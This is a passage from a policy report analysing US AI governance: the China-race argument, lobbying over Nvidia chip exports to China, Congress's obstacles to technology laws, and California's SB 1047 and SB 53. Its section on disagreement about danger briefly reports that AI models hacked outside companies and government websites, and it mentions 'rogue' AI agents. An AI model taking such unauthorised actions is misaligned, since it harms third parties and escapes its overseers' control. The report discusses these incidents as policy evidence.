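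In March 2025, OpenAI responded to the White House's request for suggestions for the AI Action Plan with a submission that mentioned China more than 30 times and in connection with every proposal, according to Transformer. OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to build data centers faster, have the government use more AI, and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the copyright request as an example of a company using the race to oppose a particular rule. Copyright has little to do with national security unless one accepts that anything that slows an American developer helps China.

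### Whether the race is a story told to avoid rules

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that companies and officials had greatly exaggerated the race. Transformer's article, by one of his co-authors, develops the argument. China's main plan for AI aims to spread AI through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. The country's latest five-year plan includes only exploring paths to general AI, and the government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need.

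If this is right, the closest race is between American companies. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes that claim and adds that people in the West use the race to justify policies that put AI companies' interests first. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

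Arbel and Tokson object to calling AI competition a race, because it has no finish line and knowledge spreads so quickly that a leader often helps its competitors catch up. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. The release still showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later. If the United States slowed down, it might therefore lose less of its lead than officials fear, because Chinese developers would have less to copy.

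Some of these arguments have good answers. A company can profit from a claim that is true, so the industry's motives do not settle whether China is competing. China could also benefit from an American slowdown without seeking AGI, since better weapons or more productive factories would be enough. The historian Ferguson (2026) treats the contest between the superpowers as real and "barely controlled." Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, such as the lead in machines that make the most advanced chips.

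As with AI investment, what officials believe matters more here than whether they are right. Biden's senior advisers seem to have been sincere about China. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that their background conversations with those advisers always came back to China, and the advisers had less reason to repeat a slogan in those conversations than in a speech.

Yet the same administration created the reporting duty, so officials can believe in a race and still favor mild restraint. A belief that both administrations shared therefore cannot by itself explain why Trump's withdrew the duty. The two administrations' views of the danger may explain more. Biden's advisers worried that AGI was close, while Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Officials who see little danger are more likely to treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma.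 But if AGI is a long way off, a short delay for testing also matters less, which weakens the case for removing rules.

### Why chip exports are a better test

When officials reject a safety law, it is hard to tell whether they were motivated by competition with China or by the companies' interests, because both are reasons to reject it. The two motives conflict over chip exports, because Nvidia wants to sell its chips in China and a government determined to keep its lead should block those sales.

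On a third reading of policy, officials want China to keep depending on American chips. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that strict controls make sense if winning means military supremacy, but that if it means economic supremacy, the contest is more like one for oil, and a government wants its companies to hold the market. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own. Money that Chinese developers pay Nvidia also does not go to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor.

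A government that wanted China to depend on its chips would sell it good ones but not the best, and would deny it the machines to make its own. The United States has long blocked China from buying the most advanced of these machines. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) describes this as the most potent US move in the contest.

### From the H20 to the H200

The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could legally sell there. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a license to sell the H20 there too. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and supplier orders it could no longer use. The decision hurt the most valuable American chipmaker to slow China, as the rivalry explanation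 predicts.

The administration reversed course three months later. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump in July, and within days the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales.

The decision looks like a victory for Nvidia, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered other explanations. He told CNBC that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack," which is the dependence strategy. He also connected the decision to a trade deal over Chinese magnets. China dominates the supply of the rare-earth metals in those magnets and had restricted exports that spring, so the administration may have traded chips for magnets.

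The revenue share is hard to explain as security policy, because a payment to the US Treasury does not reduce the danger of China having a chip. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, which suggests that they understood the dependence strategy and rejected it.

Some members of Congress wanted stricter controls. In October 2025 the Senate passed its version of the annual defense bill with the GAIN AI Act attached. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored it. Microsoft supported the act, which would have given the company first claim on scarce chips. Nvidia and the White House opposed it. In early December, shortly after Huang had visited Trump and Republican senators, congressional leaders left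 the act out of the final bill.

The episode is the best evidence in the record that lobbying influences policy. If fear of China had governed the decision, a rule that favored American buyers over Chinese ones should have passed easily. Companies are expected to lose more often when their industry is divided, and Nvidia won against some of its largest customers. But Nvidia had the usual advantage of defending existing policy. Its own effect is also uncertain because the White House opposed the rule too.

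Days later, on December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, to approved customers in China if the government received 25% of the revenue. He did not extend the permission to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department put the policy into a rule, with officials reviewing applications case by case. The rule also required exporters to certify that the United States had enough chips, which preserved a small part of the GAIN AI Act's purpose.

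Selling the H200 while withholding Blackwell is close to what a dependence strategy would involve. Phenomenal World (2025) had already described the administration's priority as exporting the whole American "stack" of chips, data storage and models instead of keeping it from rivals. But Nvidia made the same case, calling export controls "misguided" and saying that America wins by sharing its technology. An official who repeats this argument may have reached it independently or learned it from the company.

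### The remote-access rule, the hearing and the defense bill

The administration moved back toward denying China advanced chips in November 2026. Chinese developers had been renting time on these chips in other countries' data centers, which the rules on selling chips did not prevent. A rule issued on November 16 stopped them from renting large quantities of chips they could not legally buy, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). The rule also required a license for exports of AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The administration was partly restoring a Biden rule it had scrapped in May 2025, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world.

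The November rule threatened sales that Nvidia and its customers could previously make without a license, so it supports the rivalry explanation. But it came six days after the New York Times reported on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, allegedly to divert them to China. Officials probably needed more than six days to draft such a rule, though the scandal may have affected when they published it.

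Megaspeed shows how much the controls had depended on companies to police themselves. According to McGuire, Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly formed Singapore company became its owner and about three weeks after the Commerce Department barred sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Megaspeed had no customers at the time, and it ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. In June 2025, Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies not to supply, but other Nvidia customers continued to send it chips. If the government had cared above all about denying China chips, it would presumably have checked such a buyer itself.

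Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Huang said that Nvidia had complied with the law and that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He did not tell senators how many chips Megaspeed had received, which McGuire considers the most important question.

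Senators of both parties were hostile. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The White House was friendlier to Nvidia. Huang had briefly lost his job in November over the scandal, which included his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Trump called him twice during that time. Vance offered to have administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

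On the day of the hearing, Scott also agreed to attach three export-control bills to the new defense bill. Banks had added one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, to the Senate version in July (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). That act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and ban exports to China of certain advanced machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

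Nvidia and AMD had lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The debate continued in late September, when Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, and Senate Democrats pressed Trump on the subject (*AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, Roll Call, 2026). As of December 6, Congress had not passed the defense bill, but McGuire thought it would probably approve all three measures by the end of the year.

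If Congress bans Blackwell chip sales to China, Nvidia will have lost the kind of fight it won a year earlier. The loss would be limited, though, because the administration was already withholding the chips and the ban would mainly prevent Trump from changing course. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) notes that officials could still approve H200 sales case by case.

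### What the chip record favors

No single explanation fits every decision.

| Date | Decision | Reading it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Government requires a license for the H20 | Rivalry |
| July and August 2025 | Government allows H20 sales for 15% of the revenue | Lobbying, dependence or a trade bargain |
| Early December 2025 | Congress drops the GAIN AI Act | Lobbying |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Government allows H200 sales for 25% of the revenue but withholds Blackwell | Dependence, possibly encouraged by lobbying |
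| November 2026 | Government restricts remote access and exports to five more countries | Rivalry |
| December 2026 | Congress prepares to ban Blackwell sales but not H200 sales | Rivalry, within limits |

Rivalry with China seems to set a minimum level of restriction that Nvidia could not lobby away. Neither administration allowed it to sell China its best chips. Beyond that minimum, the White House was willing to trade part of the American advantage for revenue, market share or Chinese magnets, and Nvidia's access to Trump probably helped. Congress more consistently wanted to deny China the chips, but it acted only after a scandal had made Nvidia an easier target.

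More evidence could help show whether officials allow chip sales to keep China dependent on American chips or because of lobbying. If they want dependence, they should lose interest in selling once Chinese companies can make equally good chips or the Chinese government stops its companies from buying. Nvidia would still want to sell in either case. Internal documents would also help, particularly if they showed whether officials had estimated the effect on Huawei before approving H200 sales.

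The record on chip exports weakens the argument that competition with China is a reason to reject safety rules. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones. A rule requiring a month of testing before each release would shorten that lead by one month in total, rather than one month per model, if developers could work on the next model during testing. If chip sales let Chinese developers catch up by three months, the sales would shorten the lead by three times as much as the rule. An official who accepts the sales and rejects the rule must either have some other motive or believe that China's dependence on American chips is worth the lost time.

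The two policies can also be pursued together. At the hearing, Warren accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and called for a complete end to China's military use of American AI. She also promised to fight in the next Congress to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" at home.

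## Explanations from beliefs and institutions

In the explanations so far, officials respond to outside pressure from companies, donors, investors or a foreign rival. Officials themselves usually give other reasons. Some say early rules would do more harm than good, and others doubt that AI is very dangerous. Congress also passes few laws about technology, regardless of who is lobbying. If these factors account for most of the reluctance, restraint could stay weak even if AI companies stopped spending on politics.

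### Whether safety rules protect the largest companies

Some officials are convinced that strict rules would hurt small AI companies and leave the market to a few large ones. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used this argument against Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had just published a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), in which he said that something was happening inside AI systems that nobody could fully explain or predict, and called this "inherently very scary." Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

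The charge rests on the fact that some compliance costs are the same for every company. Suppose a safety law costs each developer $5 million a year. That is half the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million, but less than 0.1% for a company that earns $7 billion, which was Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time. A large company might therefore welcome a rule it would otherwise dislike if the rule drives smaller competitors out of business.

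Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, the company's chief executive responded at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Amodei pointed out that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He also argued that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He preferred a single federal standard but said AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

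The exemption addresses the concern about startups well. For a company just above the threshold, the hypothetical $5 million cost would be 1% of revenue, which is burdensome but not ruinous. Anthropic was also the only major AI company to back the bill openly, according to The Decoder, which suggests that most large developers did not expect SB 53 to protect them from competition. Anthropic could still benefit from stricter laws later, and Amodei seemed aware of the suspicion. He said that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition or be accused of doing so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

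The dispute resumed in August 2026, when Sacks, who had left the White House, repeated the charge on a podcast. Amodei then wrote that Anthropic tried to propose rules that would slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks replied that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI," like the state offices that license American drivers, with models waiting in long queues for approval. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) accepted that large companies usually find compliance easier, but noted that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000.

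The administration's rejection of the leading developers' request for an antitrust exemption in the autumn of 2026, as an attempt to keep out rivals, suggests that it believed its own argument. But the argument does little to explain why Trump withdrew Biden's reporting duty. That duty applied only to models trained with enormous computing power, so it affected hardly any small companies.

### The scholarly case for waiting

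Academic versions of this argument include concerns beyond helping large companies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, used public choice economics, which studies regulators as people with their own incentives. Ball argued that officials at a central AI regulator would know less than the companies and tend to defer to them. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens could also lobby the regulator to make AI less useful, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review its output. Ball thought elected legislators should settle such conflicts in the open.

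Ball conceded that technology companies had rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors, which weakens Sacks's charge. But he pointed out that a threshold meant for today's frontier models will eventually cover smaller companies as their models catch up. The reporting duty could have had the same problem if officials had never raised its threshold.

Ball still proposed a role for governments, which would authorize several private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The state would not restrain developers that stayed out, although they could still be sued.

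The law professor Gregory Dickinson is more skeptical of new rules. *Law Proofing the Future* applies the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can never gather the knowledge they need, because it is scattered among millions of people and much of it is unspoken. After a century of study, scientists still dispute whether moderate drinking is healthy, so Dickinson doubts that legislators can write wise rules for a technology that changes every few months. A rule based on a wrong guess may also last for years. Dickinson would rely on courts to apply existing law on fraud, negligence and contracts.

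Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators hurried to pass it because they feared voters would approve a stricter version by ballot initiative. Companies lobbied to shape the bill rather than kill it, and they won favorable definitions and exceptions. The state's own assessment expected small companies to bear a disproportionate share of the costs. Dickinson acknowledges that the law gave people meaningful new rights.

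The knowledge problem also applies to waiting, since nobody can be sure that having no rules will do less harm than having them. Courts, too, act mostly after someone has been harmed. Ball disagreed with Dickinson on this point. If criminals used AI to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, police would have to chase each case while the developer had little obligation to prevent the next one. Ball thought societies had a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse of a technology with new capabilities.

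### Disagreement about the danger

Lawmakers who agree about the costs of a rule may still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a licensing law would cost the economy $20 billion and halve the chance of an accident costing $10 trillion. If the chance without the law is *p*, the law prevents expected damage of 0.5 × *p* × $10 trillion, which exceeds its cost when *p* is above 0.4%. Even without lobbying, a senator who puts the chance at 0.1% should oppose the law and one who puts it at 5% should support it.

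American politicians disagreed sharply about the danger of AI in September 2026. AI companies had disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies and government websites, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that their own products could threaten human existence. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote that the hacking had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wanted rules before something "horrifying" happened (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). President Trump, however, called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX."

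Trump denied the danger in his post, so it is a poor example of caution under uncertainty. He also predicted that AI and data centers would be the greatest economic engine in history, and claimed that China would do nothing to hinder AI. Like the Action Plan, the post fits several explanations.

Genuine uncertainty about how dangerous a model is gives officials a better reason to postpone licensing than to abolish a reporting duty, because they should want to see the model's test results. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill follows this reasoning and would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and assess the risk of incidents such as a loss of human control. The findings could help settle some of the disagreement between skeptics and people worried about AI.

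### How Congress stops most technology bills

Even lawmakers who agree about the danger have to get a bill through Congress. Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators, because a minority can otherwise filibuster, prolonging debate to prevent a final vote. The president can then veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. *Law Proofing the Future* cites a count of more than 150 AI bills introduced in Congress in 2023 and 2024. None became a comprehensive law on frontier models.

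The Senate's most serious attempt at restraint shows how the 60-vote requirement works in practice. In September 2026, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, raised concerns as senators disagreed about how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By the end of the month, the talks had stalled and the committee could not act before the election, which Cruz said frustrated him (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

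A party with a bare majority could have passed its own version if 51 votes had been enough. Instead each side could hold out for what it wanted, and the bill never reached a vote. Lobbying may have influenced some of the senators' demands, but the rules would have made agreement difficult even without it.

An agency also needs people who can enforce a law. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, on "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise." Congress also does not always fund work it supports. Ball's example is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces chip export controls, which lacked the money to do its job properly despite support from both parties. But he notes that the American and British AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable people, so governments can overcome the staff shortage if they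 try.

These obstacles help explain why Biden relied on an executive order, which his successor could revoke on his first day in office. But they do not stop every important law. Solender lists three that passed with bipartisan majorities after the pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol: $1.2 trillion for infrastructure, $280 billion for semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades. The first two mostly provided funding, but the third limited access to guns, which a powerful lobby wanted to protect. Congress can evidently impose restrictions when enough members of both parties think a problem is urgent.

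### Ideas that senators and companies share

Beliefs can also restrain governments by making some policies seem impossible before anyone debates them. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for such beliefs in 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI oversight, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation, grouped passages of about three lines into themes, and looked for ideas that both companies and senators expressed.

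Leach identified three. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI told senators that AI might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but admitted that current systems could not. Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

Another shared idea was that nobody could stop AI. An Nvidia executive said the genie was "already out of the bottle," and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said "I don't think it's going to happen" about a pause in development, although two witnesses, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had signed a letter calling for one.

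The last idea was AI nationalism, Leach's term for the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and that regulation should too. The head of one AI company contrasted America's "market-driven" approach with China's state control. Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy, and worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

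These ideas would favor light rules even if nobody lobbied. A senator who thinks a pause is impossible will not consider its drawbacks, and one who associates regulation with China may reject a licensing requirement without looking at the details. Leach also points out that the industry contradicted itself by presenting AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that heavy regulation would halt its progress.

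The study shows that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but it doesn't show that the senators learned to talk this way from the companies. Booker spoke of the genie in the first hearing, and the Nvidia executive testified in the third. Leach interpreted the testimony without comparing it with what senators had said earlier, and did not report how often each idea came up.

The industry's presence at the hearings is also hard to measure. Leach says that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry and counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the study lists 21 witnesses. The list places eight of them in the technology industry alone and shows five more with some past or present connection to it. The others included academics, media executives and a state official.

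### Why conviction and interest are hard to separate

Sacks's investments may have shaped his opinion that AI needs few rules, or he may have invested in technology because he already believed in it. Trump wanted someone with that outlook when he appointed him. Ball had published his case against a central regulator before he advised the Trump White House. Governments usually choose advisers for their views, so an official who agrees with the industry may not have changed his mind to please it.

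Donors also choose people who already agree with them. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators oppose AI rules and 40 support them, and donors give money only to 40 of the opponents. All of the recipients oppose AI rules, compared with 20 of the other 60 legislators, or a third. The money changed nobody's opinion, though the difference between the groups could suggest that it did. The money could still affect policy by helping the recipients win their next elections.

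Politicians who go against their party's donors or leaders provide better evidence. Hawley broke with most Republicans and the White House in September 2026 by calling for AI companies to be liable for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called for state AI rules although Trump wanted to limit them. Also that September, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, attended the same conference on AI's dangers. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) reported that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were preparing a bill to ban the development of superintelligence.

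These dissenters show that neither party nor industry money fully determines a politician's position. But some of them risked little by dissenting. Sanders has always campaigned against billionaires, Bannon holds no office, and Hawley does not face re-election until 2030. They may also agree on less than their alliance suggests, because a senator who wants companies to pay for damage need not support a ban on building the technology.

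Officials who change their minds after an incident would be even more informative, because the incident gives them new information while their donors stay the same. Few senators clearly changed their minds after the hacking disclosed in 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the incidents in favor of their testing bill, but they had already written it. At Hawley's hearing, the Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst still stressed competition with China, although Ashley Moody asked witnesses about incident reporting. Trump hosted AI executives that week and announced a voluntary safety commitment that he called "morally binding." He had earlier played down the need for new guardrails while industry leaders were asking for more oversight (Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026)), so he was not simply doing what those companies wanted.

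Officials may also have changed their minds before the administration changed its approach in June 2026. But an alarming incident also attracts voters' attention, so a politician who supports restraint afterwards may be more worried about the public's reaction than about the technology. Researchers could compare members of Congress who are about to retire with those who are running again. If both groups move toward restraint after an incident, new beliefs are the more likely cause, but if only those seeking re-election move, they are probably following their voters.

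## What the industry won and lost over state AI laws

While Congress debated, legislators in California and New York passed bills to restrain frontier developers. Most of the industry wanted the strict state bills to fail, which would keep the law as it was. It also wanted federal preemption, which required Congress to pass a new law. The results help show whether industry pressure can obtain new laws or only prevent them.

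| Explanation | Prediction for strict state bills | Prediction for federal preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Industry lobbying | They fail or shrink, because lobbying favors the status quo | It fails, because the industry is now the side asking for change |
| Election spending | Legislators drop them, especially after the AI committees appeared in August 2025 | It gains votes after August 2025 |
| Economic dependence | They lose whatever threatens investment, above all in California | It passes if Congress thinks state laws endanger growth |
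| Competition with China | Little effect, since states are not responsible for defense | It passes if Congress thinks state laws slow American developers |
| Beliefs and institutions | They pass where few people can block them and officials see a danger | It stalls in the Senate, whoever is lobbying |

The lobbying and institutional explanations predict the same outcome for federal preemption of state AI laws when it needs the usual 60 Senate votes. Only a case without that requirement can distinguish between them, and one occurred in July 2025.

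### The veto of SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that meets this report's definition of state restraint. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill required developers to have a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely before they trained one. It also barred them from releasing a model, or using it internally except for training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm."

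Wiener had already weakened the bill to win support. KQED reported that he removed text that would have let the attorney general sue a company for negligent safety practices before any catastrophe happened. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show other concessions. Developers would no longer have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and the release ban would apply to models that "will" cause critical harm instead of those that "can." Another change made the bill stricter by starting yearly outside audits in 2026 instead of 2028.

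The amendments won over part of the industry. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," according to Pluribus News. Elon Musk's xAI supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that published the supporters' account. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that companies might leave California (Fortune (2024)). Several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, urged Newsom to veto the bill, while more than a hundred Hollywood stars asked him to sign it.

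Some of the lobbying was personal. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, notes that Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist close to Newsom, and that Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly worked hard to kill the bill. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, a fact that an official worried about investment might mention. But his main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

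Newsom's objection that the bill ignored small models was reasonable, but his later conduct makes it doubtful that it was decisive. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which also ignores small models. It uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but it demands less of large models than the vetoed bill did. Newsom could answer that a disclosure law is less likely to give false security, and that SB 53 requires a state department to recommend better definitions every year.

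### The ten-year ban and the 99 to 1 vote

The industry's first big attempt at preemption came in May 2025, when the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly lobbied for the ban. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed it, as did 40 state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors.

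Senators can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but its provisions have to concern federal money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband grants. States now stood to lose funding, which gave opponents another argument. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz for a five-year ban that exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, which matter to Nashville's musicians. But the exemptions did not cover laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics thought this made them nearly worthless. Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day or so, saying that the ban could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives."

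On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Even Cruz voted for removal, so far fewer than 99 senators disliked preemption. Republicans held 53 seats, and if every Democrat opposed the ban, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Once the compromise had collapsed, the other Republicans had nothing to gain by voting for an unpopular measure that was going to lose.

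The industry lost because it needed nearly every Republican senator, and a few of them had constituents whom the ban would hurt. Some of those constituents belonged to small, well-organized groups such as musicians, the kind of opponent that Olson's theory predicts will give a rich industry trouble. The filibuster cannot explain the defeat, since 50 votes and the vice president's would have been enough to keep the ban, and neither can a lack of money or access.

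### What SB 53 dropped and kept

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how California should regulate frontier models. Wiener based SB 53 on their June 2025 report. The table compares the vetoed bill with the one Newsom signed, using the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the text collected by CalMatters and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

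| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (signed, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Developer may not release them | No ban; developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down fully | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Dropped |
| Internal use | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Confidential risk summary to the state, normally every three months |
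| Computing clusters | Operators must check whether customers plan to train a covered model | Dropped |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | No board; yearly advice on definitions |
| Safety plan | Written before training and published with redactions | Published as a "frontier AI framework," also with redactions |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general | To the emergency services office within 15 days; to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
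| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected if they work on safety risks; contractors excluded |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 dropped everything in SB 1047 that would have let the state hold back a model, and most of what it kept is meant to inform officials or the public about what a developer is doing. SB 1047 would also have made developers pay for catastrophes. If a developer's violation of the law had caused deaths through a model that cost $500 million to train, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $50 million. SB 53 has no special penalty for causing harm, although victims can still sue under ordinary law. Its $1 million fine is for failures such as not filing a report or misleading the public about risks.

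SB 53 goes a little beyond disclosure, because a large developer has to follow its own published framework or risk a fine. But the company, rather than the state, decides what the framework requires, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The evidence that the industry caused some of these losses is unusually direct. The Assembly committee states that legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns." An earlier version would have required audits from 2030, covered companies with more than $100 million in revenue and allowed fines of up to $10 million. It would also have let the attorney general widen the definition of a covered developer without going back to the legislature. Legislators dropped all these provisions between the committee's first vote and its hearing that September.

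Even then, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted more changes. Anthropic supported it. California enacted the bill, so the industry could decide much of what was in the law but could not stop it from passing.

Opponents of regulation also won a small degree of preemption in SB 53, which overrides any rule on catastrophic risk from frontier models that a California city or county adopted after the start of 2025. This provision passed because it was part of a bargain that also gave supporters of regulation something they wanted.

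### A second attempt, and an order instead of a law

Supporters of federal preemption tried again in November 2025. Trump called for a single federal standard, and House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defense bill. By early December they had given up on including it. Senators in both parties had objected, and this time the bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate.

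Within days, congressional leaders also left the GAIN AI Act out of the same bill, as Nvidia had wanted. Nvidia only had to keep a provision out, while developers and their investors failed to get preemption in, even though the White House was on their side too. The comparison is imperfect because preemption would have affected far more voters than a rule about who gets to buy chips first, but few legislative fights are likely to come closer to a controlled test of the status quo's advantage.

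Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband money from them, much as Cruz had tried to do by statute.

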